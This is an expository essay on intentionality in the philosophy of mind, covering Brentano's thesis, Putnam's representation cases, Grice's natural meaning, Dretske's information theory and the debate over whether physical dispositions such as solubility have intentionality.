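# Why physical states can look as if they are about something, and how mental states depend on causal context for their meaning

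## What it means for a state to be about something

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A belief about the weather has it, and so do a fear of dogs and a memory of last summer. Stones and puddles do not seem to have it. Since a brain is also a physical thing, philosophers have long asked how anything physical could be about anything else. One answer is that a physical state taken by itself is about nothing, even if it looks as though it is, and that a mental state is about something because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes.

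A woman on a bus to work comes to believe that her kitchen window is open. The content of her belief is what it represents, namely that the window is open. Whatever happens in her when she has this belief happens on the bus, but the window is three miles away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* treats cases like this as a central puzzle. A belief seems to be internal to one person, yet it also seems essential to the belief that it relates that person to something else, which may be distant in space or time.

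### Brentano's thesis

Franz Brentano brought the notion of intentionality into modern philosophy in his 1874 *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, borrowing the word from the medieval Scholastics. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has an object, in the way that whoever loves loves something and whoever judges affirms or denies something, and that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." The claim that all and only mental states have intentionality is now called Brentano's thesis. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, counts six ways of distinguishing the mental from the physical in the same chapter of Brentano's book, including that mental phenomena have no extension in space. Brentano wrote that intentionality characterises the mental best.

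Brentano's successors changed his thesis a good deal. His examples of physical phenomena include a colour, warmth, and a chord that someone hears. As Crane points out in *Brentano on intentionality*, these are appearances, so Brentano was sorting the data of consciousness, not comparing minds with brains. His phrase "intentional inexistence" has also misled readers. Crane takes it to mean that the object exists *in* the mental act, and to have nothing to do with objects that don't exist. The version familiar to English-speaking philosophers owes much to Roderick Chisholm, who in the 1950s turned the thesis into one about the sentences that describe mental states and used it, as Brentano never did, to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

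In its modern form the thesis consists of two claims, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) treats separately. The first is that all mental states have intentionality. Pain looks like a counterexample, but *Intentionality* argues that pains in the left and right hands might feel exactly alike except for where they seem to be, and that this is a difference in what they are directed at. The nagging quality of a toothache is harder to explain this way. The second claim, that only mental states have intentionality, matters more here. Books are an obvious objection, since they have no minds but contain sentences that are about things. Dispositions such as the brittleness of glass are another, because they seem to point towards events that may never happen.

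A physicalist has a further reason to restate Brentano's thesis. If physicalism is true, mental states are physical, so Brentano's contrast between the mental and the physical needs to be reformulated. The remaining questions are whether anything non-mental has intentionality and what distinguishes the physical states that have it from those that do not.

### The usual signs

Philosophers recognise intentionality by a handful of features, and the woman on the bus can supply most of them.

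Suppose a woman fears a burglar she thinks is climbing in, but there is no burglar. Her fear still has an object, in the sense that we can say what she fears, even though nothing in the world corresponds to it. Anscombe, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981), shows how odd this is by comparing worshipping with biting. Nobody can bite what does not exist, yet the Greeks worshipped Zeus. She argues that they were not worshipping their idea of Zeus, just as a person thinking of Winston Churchill is not thinking of the idea of him. By 1911, Brentano had come to doubt that thinking is strictly a relation. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, whereas thinking of something requires only that the thinker exist. He suggested calling thinking "quasi-relational".

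Her belief about the window can also be false. Representing things as they are not is called misrepresentation, and a puddle cannot do it. The capacity to misrepresent is a sign that a state is about something, but not every such state has it. Knowledge is intentional, yet nobody can know that the window is open when it is shut. Belief, the central case, does have this capacity, so a theory of belief must allow for error.

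A state also presents its object in a particular way. Suppose a woman believes that her kitchen window is open, and doesn't know that it is the oldest window in the street. She does not believe that the oldest window in the street is open, although it is the same window. Anscombe finds the same feature in action. A man may mean to use the pen in his hand without meaning to use Smith's pen, and be embarrassed to learn that it is Smith's.

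Finally, an intentional state can leave details unsettled. If the window is open, it is open by some exact distance, but her belief need not specify one. In Anscombe's example, one can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but one cannot hit a man without hitting one of some particular height. Anscombe connects this feature with the previous one. Because a thought can leave out so much about its object, some true descriptions of the object will not be ones under which the thinker is thinking of it.

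### Two neighbouring words

Intentionality is broader than intending to do something. If the woman plans to go home at lunchtime and shut the window, her intention is an intentional state, but so are her belief and her fear, which are not plans. The words are similar because of the Latin *tendere* and an old picture of the mind as a bow aimed at a target. Anscombe thought intentionality was deeply linked to action, and she modelled her list of signs on that link. According to Place (1999), in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, she was the only writer on the subject to see a special connection between the two.

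Intensionality, spelt with an "s", is a feature of sentences. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus, so swapping one for the other in "Hesperus is shining" cannot change whether the sentence is true. But if Ava does not know that the names refer to the same planet, "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" may be true while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false. A sentence is intensional if such a swap can change its truth value.

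Chisholm hoped to use this feature as a test for the mental, since sentences about beliefs so often have it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia gives counterexamples in both directions. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Ajar, because Ajar was Gary's other name. The report of seeing stays true when the names are swapped, even though seeing is, on most views, an intentional state. Conversely, a sentence stating a law of nature can be intensional, though a law is not about anything in the way a belief is. Suppose it is a law that all Ps are Q, and everything that is Q also happens to be R. It may still not be a law that all Ps are R. In 1968 the logician William Kneale proposed using "intentional" for states and "intensional" for sentences, and some later writers, including Place, have kept to this.

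### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

The objection about books calls for a distinction between aboutness that a thing has on its own and aboutness that it gets from something else. Searle illustrates this distinction in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* with three statements about thirst. When a person who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty", that person is in a real state of thirst, which includes a desire to drink. The state has original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic". The French sentence *j'ai grand soif* really means "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. When a gardener calls an unwatered lawn thirsty, the lawn has no desire and no meaning, and only behaves somewhat like a thing that has them. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at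 all.

A defender of Brentano's thesis can use this distinction to answer the objection, since sentences in books have only derived intentionality and the thesis concerns the original kind. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that natural selection produced the supposedly original kind. Searle defends the related line between original and as-if intentionality by arguing that without it everything becomes mental. A dropped stone moves in a regular way, so one could just as well say that it wants to reach the centre of the earth. This shows that a line is needed somewhere, but not what puts a thirsty person on one side of it and a thirsty lawn on the other.

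### Types, tokens and relational properties

Two more distinctions are necessary for stating the argument, and neither has anything special to do with the mind.

Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, introduces the distinction between types and tokens with a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two types, or kinds of word, and four tokens, or particular inscriptions. The terms come from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, and they apply to mental states as well. Pain is a type, and the pain in someone's knee this morning is a token of it. The claim that mental states are physical states can therefore mean two things. It may mean that each *type* of mental state is a type of physical state, so that pain is always the same sort of event in the brain. Or it may mean only that each *token* of a mental state is a token of some physical state, which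 allows two people's pains to be physically quite different.

The second distinction is between the properties a thing has in itself and those it has through its relations. A ball is round regardless of its surroundings, but whether it is in Rhode Island or was once owned by somebody's sister depends on other things, as the encyclopedia article *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties* explains. A thing can gain or lose relational properties without changing in itself. When Socrates died in Athens, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, and she would have become one at that moment wherever she was and whatever her state. The philosopher Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* contrasts it with the real change that Socrates underwent.

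Similarly, if a neighbour shuts the kitchen window while the woman is on the bus, her belief goes from true to false even though nothing in her changes.

Searle calls a state's aboutness "intrinsic" when it is real and does not come from a user or interpreter. This differs from the ordinary sense of the word, in which the moon's mass is intrinsic to it but its being a satellite is not, because it is a satellite only relative to the earth. Searle also believes that content does not depend on relations to things outside the mind, but he says that the distinction between original, derived and as-if intentionality does not rest on this belief. So a state's aboutness could depend on the state's relations to the world without coming from any user or interpreter, a possibility the argument requires.

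### The two halves of the argument

The first half concerns physical states, such as a pattern of activity in nerve cells or an arrangement of marks on a surface. A physical state is the same state whatever caused it and whatever surrounds it. It can therefore resemble a thought, or match the physical side of one in every detail, and still be about nothing.

According to the second half, a mental occurrence gets its meaning from the stimuli that typically cause it and the behaviour it typically causes. The woman's belief is about an open window because beliefs of that type typically arise from things like seeing a window open and lead people to go back and shut it. A state without any such connections would not be that belief.

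The two halves of the claim have different defenders, and a person can accept one without the other. To establish the first half, a defender has to show that physical states belong to their types because of their intrinsic features. But "satellite" is a good physical description and it is relational, so the defender has to say which physical descriptions count and why the relevant descriptions of brains are among them. The defender also has to show that intrinsic features don't guarantee aboutness, so that of two states of the same physical type, one might be about something and the other not. Anyone who thinks that a thinker's internal features determine what their thoughts are about will deny this.

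The second half of the claim is that a belief's *content*, and not only its truth, depends on its relations to other things. Nobody disputes that shutting the window makes the woman's belief false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses and not about sheep, and it divides the historical answers into those that appeal to the thought's intrinsic features and those that appeal to causes. A defender of the second half has to show that causes and effects determine a belief's content. Showing that beliefs have causes and effects is not enough, because these might merely accompany a content that something else has settled.

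The word "typically" is also needed to explain how a belief can be false. Suppose the woman shut the window before she left, and a cold draught on the bus caused her belief. Her belief is still about the window, and it is false. If the content of each token were determined by its own cause, she would have a true belief about a draught, and mistakes of this kind could not happen. Content must therefore depend on the typical causes of that type of belief, and a defender of this view has to explain which causes are typical.

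If every token thought is a token brain state, then its physical condition is the same whatever caused it, yet it is the thought it is only because of its causes and effects. This is not obviously a contradiction, because one thing can have both kinds of property. Xanthippe's height was a fact about her alone, but she was a widow because her husband, Socrates, had died. The view still has to show that being a thought about a window is more like being a widow than like being a certain height.

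## Patterns and traces that resemble representations

Hilary Putnam opened his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History* with a series of cases in which something looks exactly like a representation but is not one. Ludwig (1992) reconstructs them in order in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*.

In Putnam's example, an ant crawling across a beach leaves a line in the sand that looks like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant is not trying to draw anything. Putnam concludes that the line does not depict Churchill, though a passer-by can see it as a picture of him. Ludwig adds that this holds even if the line is physically identical to one that a person drew on the same beach as a picture of Churchill. The case shows that resemblance alone is not enough to make a line a picture of something.

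Likeness has other problems as an explanation of representation. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that likeness is mutual, while representation usually is not. Churchill looks as much like his portrait as it looks like him, but he does not represent it. In 1977, the philosopher Dennis Stampe asked what makes a photograph a photo of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. It looks equally like both of them, and a bad photo might not look much like either. It seems to be a photo of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera.

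Suppose next that the ant's track spells "Churchill". The word looks nothing like the man, so resemblance can't connect the track to him. A convention among speakers normally connects the name with the man, but the ant has no part in it. The track's shape makes it a token of the same type as the name on the spine of a biography, yet nobody has referred to anyone.

These cases may seem too easy, because "picture" and "name" could be words like "gift", which apply only to things with a certain kind of history. If so, it is no surprise that an accident cannot produce a picture or a name. A thought might be different, which is why Putnam's next cases concern what goes on in a mind.

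### From the beach into the mind

In one thought experiment, humanlike beings live on a distant planet without trees and have never seen or heard of one. One of them finds a sheet of paper on which spilled paint has accidentally formed what looks exactly like a picture of a tree. The finder then has a mental image exactly like one that a person on Earth might have of a tree. No tree played any part in producing the paint pattern or the mental image, so the case removes the causal connection with trees while keeping a perfect likeness, this time in the mind of a conscious being.

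According to Putnam, the image is still not of a tree. He says it represents only whatever strange object the picture represents, and he leaves open what that is. The case shows that an image can resemble a tree without being an image of one, and it suggests that what an image represents depends on where it came from. It does not show that a mental image can be about nothing at all.

Putnam also describes someone who memorises a speech in Japanese from the radio, without knowing the language, and runs through it silently. He holds that the words going through this person's mind refer to nothing, even if hypnosis adds a feeling of understanding. The two cases can be combined into one where a person has all the images and words that go through an English speaker's mind when thinking about trees, and the same feeling of understanding, but is not thinking about trees. Putnam thinks this is very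 unlikely ever to happen, but his argument requires only that it is possible.

According to Putnam, the ant's line looks like a picture because observers apply their conventions for drawing people to it without noticing. Under those conventions, a line of this shape would depict Churchill. In Searle's terms, the line has only as-if intentionality until somebody uses it to represent something, which gives it derived intentionality. If the passer-by points to it to show a child what Churchill looked like, it begins to serve as a picture, although the line itself has not changed.

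### "Magical" theories of reference

A natural response is that pictures and words get their aboutness from thoughts, which are about things in their own right. Some philosophers have gone further and concluded that the mind is not physical. They reason that no physical object refers to anything by itself but thoughts do, so thoughts are not physical objects.

Putnam calls this inference too quick. Its second premise is that thoughts refer, but the conclusion requires that they refer *by themselves*. The mental image of the spilled paint and the Japanese speech count against that stronger claim. Both are in a mind, yet the image is not of a tree, just as the line in the sand is not of Churchill. If a mental image needs something more to be about trees, it needs it whether or not the mind is physical.

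Putnam calls the view that mental items refer by their own nature a "magical" theory of reference. He compares it to the old belief that a name has a necessary connection with its bearer, so that knowing someone's true name gives power over them. As Ludwig explains it, Putnam objects that such a theory leaves out what makes a thought refer to one thing and not another, and so amounts to refusing to give a theory. Putnam concludes that people can refer to a kind of thing only if they have had the right sort of causal contact with it, and he uses this to argue that we are not brains in a vat.

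The charge of magic works against someone who says that thoughts refer but doesn't explain how. It has less force against someone who tries to explain reference by features inside the thinker, because that person is offering a theory. Against this opponent, Putnam has to rely on his cases, which Ludwig thinks wrongly assume that a thought can seem the same from within while its content changes or disappears. Ludwig holds that thinkers can know the content of a thought only by how it seems from within, so if the assumption were true, people could not know what they were thinking. The cases do not support Putnam's causal theory if the assumption is false, though the theory might still be true. The objection does not affect the case of the ant, because there is no way that a line in the sand seems from within.

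### Traces with a regular cause

The ant's line resembles Churchill by accident. Tree rings do not look like years, but they have a regular cause. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings normally comes from a tree that lived twelve years. Similarly, smoke over a forest comes from a fire. People say that the rings mean twelve years and that the smoke means fire, though nobody had to intend or agree on these meanings.

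Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished this sense of the word "mean" from the one that applies to language. He compared the sentence "Those spots mean measles" with the remark that three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. He gave several tests for telling them apart:

- If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and it would be a contradiction to add that he hasn't. With the bell, one can add that the bus is not full and that the conductor has made a mistake.
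- Somebody, namely the conductor, meant something by the rings on the bell, or should have. It does not follow from the sentence about measles that anybody meant anything by the spots.
- What the bell means can go in quotation marks, as in "the bus is full". What the spots mean cannot.
- "The fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" is a fair restatement of the first sentence. A similar sentence about the fact that the bell rang three times might be true, but it would not have the same meaning as the original.

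By these tests, the natural meaning of the ant's track is that an ant came this way. The track has no meaning of either kind about Churchill.

Grice went on to analyse non-natural meaning in terms of intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, and intend the audience to form that belief by recognising this intention. Grice compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X and drawing him a picture of the same behaviour. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if someone had left it in his room by accident, so Grice denied that it has non-natural meaning. The drawing would inform Mr X only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. The ant's line has neither the photograph's connection with its subject nor the drawing's connection with an intention.

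Grice also rejected an account of non-natural meaning that resembles the second half of the argument about minds. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if it tends to result from an attitude in the speaker and to produce one in the hearer, because of how people have learned to use it. Grice replied that people tend to put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are. But putting on a tail coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way a remark does, so typical causes and effects are not enough for this kind of meaning.

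Grice's remedy was to appeal to the speaker's intentions, but that cannot explain aboutness in general, because an intention is itself about something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Grice did not explain where the contents of intentions come from. Anyone who holds that mental states depend on causal context for their meaning must therefore find some other difference between a belief and a tail coat.

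### Whether a trace can be wrong

Suppose a tree lives for twelve years, but the weather in one of them is so bad that it adds no ring. A forester who counts the stump's eleven rings and concludes that the tree was eleven years old misinterprets them. By Grice's first test, the rings never meant that the tree was eleven, because it wasn't. In Grice's own example, someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect B. If the plan works, the detective has a false belief, but nothing about the handkerchief is false.

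It is hard to explain why the stump's missing ring would misrepresent the tree's age, even though eleven rings normally indicate eleven years. The rings match exactly the number of years in which the tree grew enough to form one. Only foresters who want to know the tree's age have a reason to treat the missing ring as an error. By contrast, if the woman on the bus shut her kitchen window and now believes it is open, she is wrong whether or not anyone else cares about the window.

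Instruments are harder to classify. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language*, a 2010 paper, argues that devices which display information in conventional symbols blur Grice's line between natural signs and language. A digital thermometer's display depends on the room's temperature much as smoke depends on fire, but it consists of numerals, and it is wrong if it shows 20 degrees in a 15-degree room. It can be wrong because its makers designed it to show the temperature, whereas nobody designed tree rings to show a tree's age. Nobody designed the woman's belief either, so how it can be wrong needs another explanation.

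### A thin kind of aboutness

The fact that a tree ring cannot be wrong does not prove that it is about nothing. Knowledge cannot be false either, and knowledge is about things. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, argues that natural signs already have a degree of intentionality. He starts from information, which on his view exists whether or not anyone interprets it. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

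P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. In other words, the signal makes certain something that was not certain before. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if, given its reading, there must be some. It follows that nothing can carry false information.

The probabilities must reflect a lawful connection. Suppose that whenever A dials B's number, C happens to dial D's. D's phone then rings every time A calls B, but Dretske denies that the ringing carries any information about A, because the match is a coincidence. The ant's line carries no information about Churchill's face for the same reason.

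Information in this sense has one of the usual signs of intentionality. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, someone's brain state may carry the information that a thing is spherical but not that it is plastic. Likewise, the woman on the bus can believe that her kitchen window is open without believing that the oldest window in the street is open, even if they are the same window. Dretske concludes that even voltmeters and thermometers have "traces of mentality", and that people differ from them in their degree of intentionality.

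*Dretske's Compass*, a teaching note from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out a version of this argument. A compass indicates magnetic north, but it does not indicate the habitat of polar bears, even if polar bears live there. The sentence "the compass indicates magnetic north" is therefore intensional, meaning that swapping one description of the place for another can make it false. The argument then needs the premise that a thing has original intentionality if a sentence ascribing a property to it is intensional. The note raises the possibility of counterexamples to this premise. Statements of laws of nature seem to be counterexamples, since they too can be intensional, yet copper is not about electricity just because it is a law that copper conducts it. The compass may still be about something in a thin sense, but the intensionality of sentences about it does not establish this.

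Dretske attributes to information only a "first order of intentionality", which, unlike belief, cannot be false and cannot distinguish properties linked by a law of nature. Any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, but a child can believe that something is water without having any beliefs about oxygen. To allow for error, Dretske adds that a type of brain state can acquire through learning the role of carrying certain information, which makes his account an information-based theory of content.

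If natural signs have a thin kind of aboutness, Brentano's thesis that only mental states have intentionality is false as it stands. This is less of a problem for the claim that a physical state by itself is about nothing, because the rings in a stump carry information about the tree's age only through the way they formed. A sculptor working from imagination could carve rings of the same widths into a block of resin, and they would carry no information about how long anything had lived.

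## Dispositions that seem directed at what has not yet happened

A grain of salt is a harder case than a tree ring for anyone who holds that a physical state by itself is about nothing. The grain is soluble in water whatever its history, even if it never meets water. Solubility is a disposition, a property defined by what its bearer would do in certain conditions. Philosophers call what the bearer would do, here dissolving, the disposition's manifestation. Nobody can explain solubility without mentioning dissolving, even when the grain never dissolves. So the salt can seem directed at an event that never happens, much as a woman can fear a burglar who does not exist.

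The grain's cubic shape is different from its solubility. Oderberg (2017) points out in *Finality revived* that an object displays its shape simply by having it, and that the shape does not point to any further event. Philosophers who think that dispositions really are directed at their manifestations call this directedness "physical intentionality". If it is aboutness, then Brentano's thesis that only mental states have intentionality is false. The first half of the argument would also be in doubt, because the salt would be about dissolving independently of its past and its surroundings.

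### Salt that never meets water

Much of this debate goes back to a 1986 article by C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer, who matched each of the usual signs of intentionality with a different physical example, such as a machine capable of affecting the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, found these examples contrived and tested all the signs on a single pair of examples, a man called Joe who wants to eat an apple and a pane of glass liable to break. The same test gives a mixed result for the salt.

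The salt does have directedness, because we can't say what solubility is without mentioning dissolving, just as we can't say what state Joe is in without mentioning eating an apple. Molnar (2003), in *Powers*, adds that a disposition has many true descriptions, but only the one that mentions its manifestation reveals what it is.

The object of the salt's disposition also need not exist. Joe may never eat an apple, and the salt may never dissolve. Chisholm's version of this test was stricter, because it required that denying the statement also leave the matter open. Denying that a crystal is soluble in water does settle the matter, since an insoluble crystal will not dissolve in water. But Place notes that the same is true of some mental states, since a person who does not know the answer to a question will not supply it. More seriously, the fact that the object need not exist is weak evidence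 of anything. Oderberg observes that "it is possible that it will rain" does not imply that it will, though a possibility is not about rain in the way a thought is. He also notes that some dispositions, such as human mortality, are bound to manifest.

The next sign is indeterminacy. Joe wants an apple, but not one of any particular size, and salt is soluble in water, but not at any particular time or in any particular glass. The philosopher Alexander Bird objected that every actual dissolving would be determinate in these respects, and that infinitely many determinate events do not add up to an indeterminate one. Oderberg replies that this confuses what a disposition is for with the ways it can manifest. Joe's case supports him, because any apple Joe eats will have an exact size, and this does not make his desire more specific. Molnar thought he had found a deeper indeterminacy in radium.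 A radium atom has a 0.04 per cent chance of decaying within a year but no definite moment at which it must decay, just as someone who expects a phone call "soon" does not expect it at a definite time. This comparison is less convincing, because an event can be a matter of chance without anything being vague or unspecified.

The salt fails the test of presenting its object in a particular way. If salt is soluble in water, and water is a town's favourite drink, then salt is soluble in the town's favourite drink. Molnar disputes this kind of inference. Acid can turn litmus paper red, and British post boxes are red, but he denies that acid has the power to turn paper the colour of post boxes, because the Post Office could repaint them. Oderberg answers that acid can turn paper the colour that post boxes actually are. The inference seems to fail only if "the colour of post boxes" means whatever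 colour they happen to have. An ambiguity of this kind doesn't explain why Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Place reports that all his attempts to construct a case like Ava's with the pane of glass failed.

In a more intricate example from Martin and Pfeifer, an acid could turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object in a certain place. The only pink object there was also the only object there with a certain mass, but it does not follow that the acid could turn the paper into the only object with that mass. Oderberg explains this with a puzzle from the medieval logician John Buridan: you bought raw meat yesterday, and you ate what you bought, so you ate raw meat. This inference fails because you cooked the meat in between, and the litmus inference fails because the paper already had that mass before the acid touched it. Neither mistake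 concerns how a state presents its object.

The salt also cannot be in error. Martin and Pfeifer did count it as a sign of intentionality that "Joe hopes that it will rain" leaves open whether it will rain. To apply this to the glass, Place had to use the awkward sentence "It is liable to be true that the pane of glass breaks", and even that means only that an event may or may not happen. Unlike the woman on the bus when her window is shut, the salt in the jar is not wrong about anything if it stays dry. This shows that the salt has nothing like a belief, but it doesn't prove that the salt has no intentionality of any kind, because desires cannot be false either.

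### Rival conclusions

Martin and Pfeifer concluded that the usual signs of intentionality are inadequate, because they fail to distinguish mental states from the dispositions of things like salt. Intentionality must therefore be something else, and they looked for it in perception.

Place drew the opposite conclusion. He took "intentionality" to be a technical term for whatever philosophers' criteria pick out, so if the criteria pick out dispositions, intentionality is the mark of the dispositional and not of the mental. To support this, he separated the signs of intentionality that belong to states from those that belong to sentences. Directedness, the possible non-existence of the object and indeterminacy belong to states, and he thought all three expressed the idea that a disposition is orientated towards an event that has not happened, may never happen, and has no precise form until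 it does. He explained the failure of swaps such as "Hesperus" for "Phosphorus" as a feature of quotation. A report of Ava's belief gives roughly what she would say, so changing the name misquotes her.

Place also held that every intentional state is a disposition. Oderberg objects that a birdwatcher's thought about the birds in his binoculars is something happening at that moment, an exercise of his ability to think rather than the ability itself. If so, its physical counterpart is dissolving rather than solubility, and dissolving does not point to a further event in the way solubility does. Place's claim is more plausible for standing states. The woman can go on believing that her window is open while she reads the newspaper, and part of believing this is that she would go back and shut it if she could.

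Molnar accepted physical intentionality but denied that it involves content. His opponents argued that a state can be directed at something only by representing it, and that solubility does not represent dissolving. Molnar replied that a pain is directed at the place where it hurts, which may not exist, as when someone feels pain in an amputated foot. Yet he argued that a headache just is the head hurting, not a description of the head as hurting. So one kind of mental state is directed at something without representing it, and the same could be true of physical dispositions.

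The example is controversial because some philosophers, including Dretske, hold that pains represent damage to the body. Molnar countered that a headache means congested sinuses only in the way that spots mean measles. If the sinuses are clear, the headache did not mean that they were congested, so it did not misrepresent them. He also admitted that physical and mental directedness are not exactly alike. For example, people can wish for the impossible, but nothing has the power to bring it about.

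If Molnar is right, Brentano's thesis is false, but the first half of the argument can still hold if it is clarified to say that a physical state has no content by itself. The salt would be directed at dissolving by its own nature, but it would not represent anything as being the case, and Molnar does not claim that it has content.

### The objection from panpsychism

In *Intentionality and the physical*, Mumford (1999) objected that talk of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism, the view that there is something mental in everything. He asked whether a soluble substance "strives" to dissolve. He thought a functionalist account could offer the same advantages without this danger. On his approach, calling salt soluble, unlike calling it cubic, entails a conditional statement that uses no mental terms, for instance that the salt would dissolve if someone put it in water.

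The objection works only if anything with intentionality has a mind. Molnar pointed out that this is Brentano's thesis, the claim he was denying. He accepted that anyone who gives up the thesis needs another way to distinguish minds from everything else, and he suggested consciousness. Place replied to Mumford that dispositions are directed in some sense and that every theory of them has to explain how, and Oderberg endorses this reply.

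Mumford's conditional may not be enough to explain this directedness. C. B. Martin had described cases in which the event that would trigger a disposition also gives the object that disposition. For example, an insoluble crystal might be in a jar with a device that makes it soluble the instant water touches it. The crystal would dissolve if someone put it in water, but it is not soluble now. Mumford used Martin's argument against attempts to explain directedness by what would happen in the right conditions, and Place replied that the argument rested on a mistake about the form of such conditionals. Still, the case seems awkward for anyone who explains dispositions through conditionals, including Mumford.

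William Bauer has since defended physical intentionality at book length. In an interview, NC State's *Bauer on Powers and Intentionality* (2025), he says that causal powers "just are intentional states". He believes that intentionality is found everywhere from subatomic particles to animals and societies, though not always with consciousness. He bases this on Pfeifer's idea of "panintentionality", which he distinguishes from panpsychism. Bauer (2022), in *Powers from the Inside*, treats both directedness and information as essential to a disposition. Unlike Molnar, he thinks that whatever is directed also represents. This view conflicts with the first half of the argument, because it implies that the salt in the jar represents dissolving by itself. Bauer therefore also needs to explain what it would be for the salt to represent something wrongly, or why this kind of representation does not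 allow for mistakes.

Bird doubts that the metaphysics of dispositions can explain representation at all. Mumford's *Where the Real Power Lies* quotes him dismissing such hopes as "moonshine", and argues against him. Bird complains that philosophers give a dispositional account of some phenomenon and wrongly infer that they have shown the value of a whole theory of powers. His complaint is relevant to Place's view because, even if Joe's desire is a disposition, the features it shares with brittle glass may not explain why it is a desire for an apple.

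### What physical powers leave out

Oderberg thinks both sides have noticed something real and misnamed it. Salt placed in water dissolves rather than turning into gold, but its solubility does not depend on when this happens or whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. He calls this combination of a fixed range and freedom within it "specific indifference", and identifies it with what medieval philosophers called finality, or being ordered to an end, which requires no striving or awareness. He argues that thoughts have specific indifference too, which is why physical things seem to show the signs of intentionality.

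According to Oderberg, physical powers lack abstraction, the ability to consider a thing in some respects and not others. "Salt can dissolve in water" is an incomplete description of salt's power, because salt dissolves by one particular process, in which water molecules break the bonds between its ions. It cannot dissolve the way sugar does. But if the birdwatcher is thinking about how birds fly and not about how they breed, "He is thinking about how birds fly" is a complete description of his thought, even though the thought leaves out most of what is true of birds.

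This is a real difference, but it excludes other animals from the mental. By "mental" Oderberg means what belongs to rational creatures, and he denies that other animals represent what they feel. A dog that hears footsteps and expects its owner would then have only the same sort of directedness as salt. Abstraction also does not explain how a thought gets its object. Leaving out the facts about breeding makes a thought about birds more selective, but it does not make the thought about birds.

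### Whether thoughts depend on their objects

Bird proposed two further signs of intentionality and thought dispositions lack both. As reported in Bauer (2016), *Physical Intentionality, Extrinsicness, and the Direction of Causation*, the signs are that thoughts are extrinsic and that objects cause thoughts, not the other way round. These two signs are closer to the argument about causal context than any of the usual ones.

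Thoughts are extrinsic if they depend on things outside the thinker. Putnam, for example, held that thoughts about trees depend on causal contact with trees. Salt's solubility, however, seems not to depend on anything outside the salt. Oderberg remarks that salt would be soluble in water even if there were no water, just as a person could have the power of hearing in a world without sounds. If thoughts are extrinsic and solubility is not, then solubility is not a kind of thought, however many other features they share.

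Bauer replies that "extrinsic" has two relevant meanings and that dispositions closely parallel thoughts on both. In one sense, which Bauer (2022) uses to describe this sign in *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, a state is extrinsic if it is directed at something outside itself. He is clearly right about this sense, since dissolving is not part of solubility, just as the kitchen window is not part of the woman's belief. But this was already true of directedness, and Putnam's examples aren't needed to establish it.

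The argument depends on the stronger sense, in which a state is extrinsic if it could not be the state it is without certain things outside its bearer. Some dispositions may be extrinsic even in this sense. A key can no longer open a particular door once a locksmith changes the lock, though the key itself has not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether all dispositions are intrinsic. But if some dispositions are extrinsic, it does not follow that solubility is. The key also depends on its surroundings in a different way from the belief. It loses its ability as soon as the lock changes, whereas if a builder bricks up the kitchen window while the woman is on the bus, her belief is still about that window. On Putnam's view, her belief requires past contact with its object, which may no longer exist.

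So the contrast between the woman's belief and the solubility of salt still holds, but only for someone who already accepts that content depends on things outside the thinker. An internalist denies this, and so would not agree that being extrinsic is a sign of intentionality. Because the contrast follows from the claim that mental states depend on causal context, a defender of the argument cannot use it as independent evidence for that claim.

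### Which causes which

Bird's other sign concerns the direction of causation. The open window causes the woman to believe that it is open. Salt's solubility, by contrast, exists before the dissolving and, together with the water, causes it.

Bauer answers that this contrast ignores complications on both sides. Intentions are an obvious one on the mental side. If the woman plans to shut the window at lunchtime, her plan precedes the shutting and helps to cause it. Place suggests that an intention can be understood as a disposition whose manifestation is the action, which would give it the same causal order as solubility. Desires are similar, since Joe can want to eat an apple he has not yet eaten. Beliefs about the future are different again, because tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's belief that it will rain. The direction of causation therefore fails as a general test for the mental,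 and Bauer is right that it is not essential to intentionality.

Plans and desires can precede the events they are directed at, just as solubility precedes dissolving, but they also depend on earlier effects of the things they concern. The woman has not yet shut the window, but she has seen it and opened it, and on a causal view of content this is why her plan concerns that window. Joe has not eaten this apple, but he has come across apples, or at least heard of them from people who have. A grain of salt, however, can be soluble in water without having had any direct or indirect contact with water.

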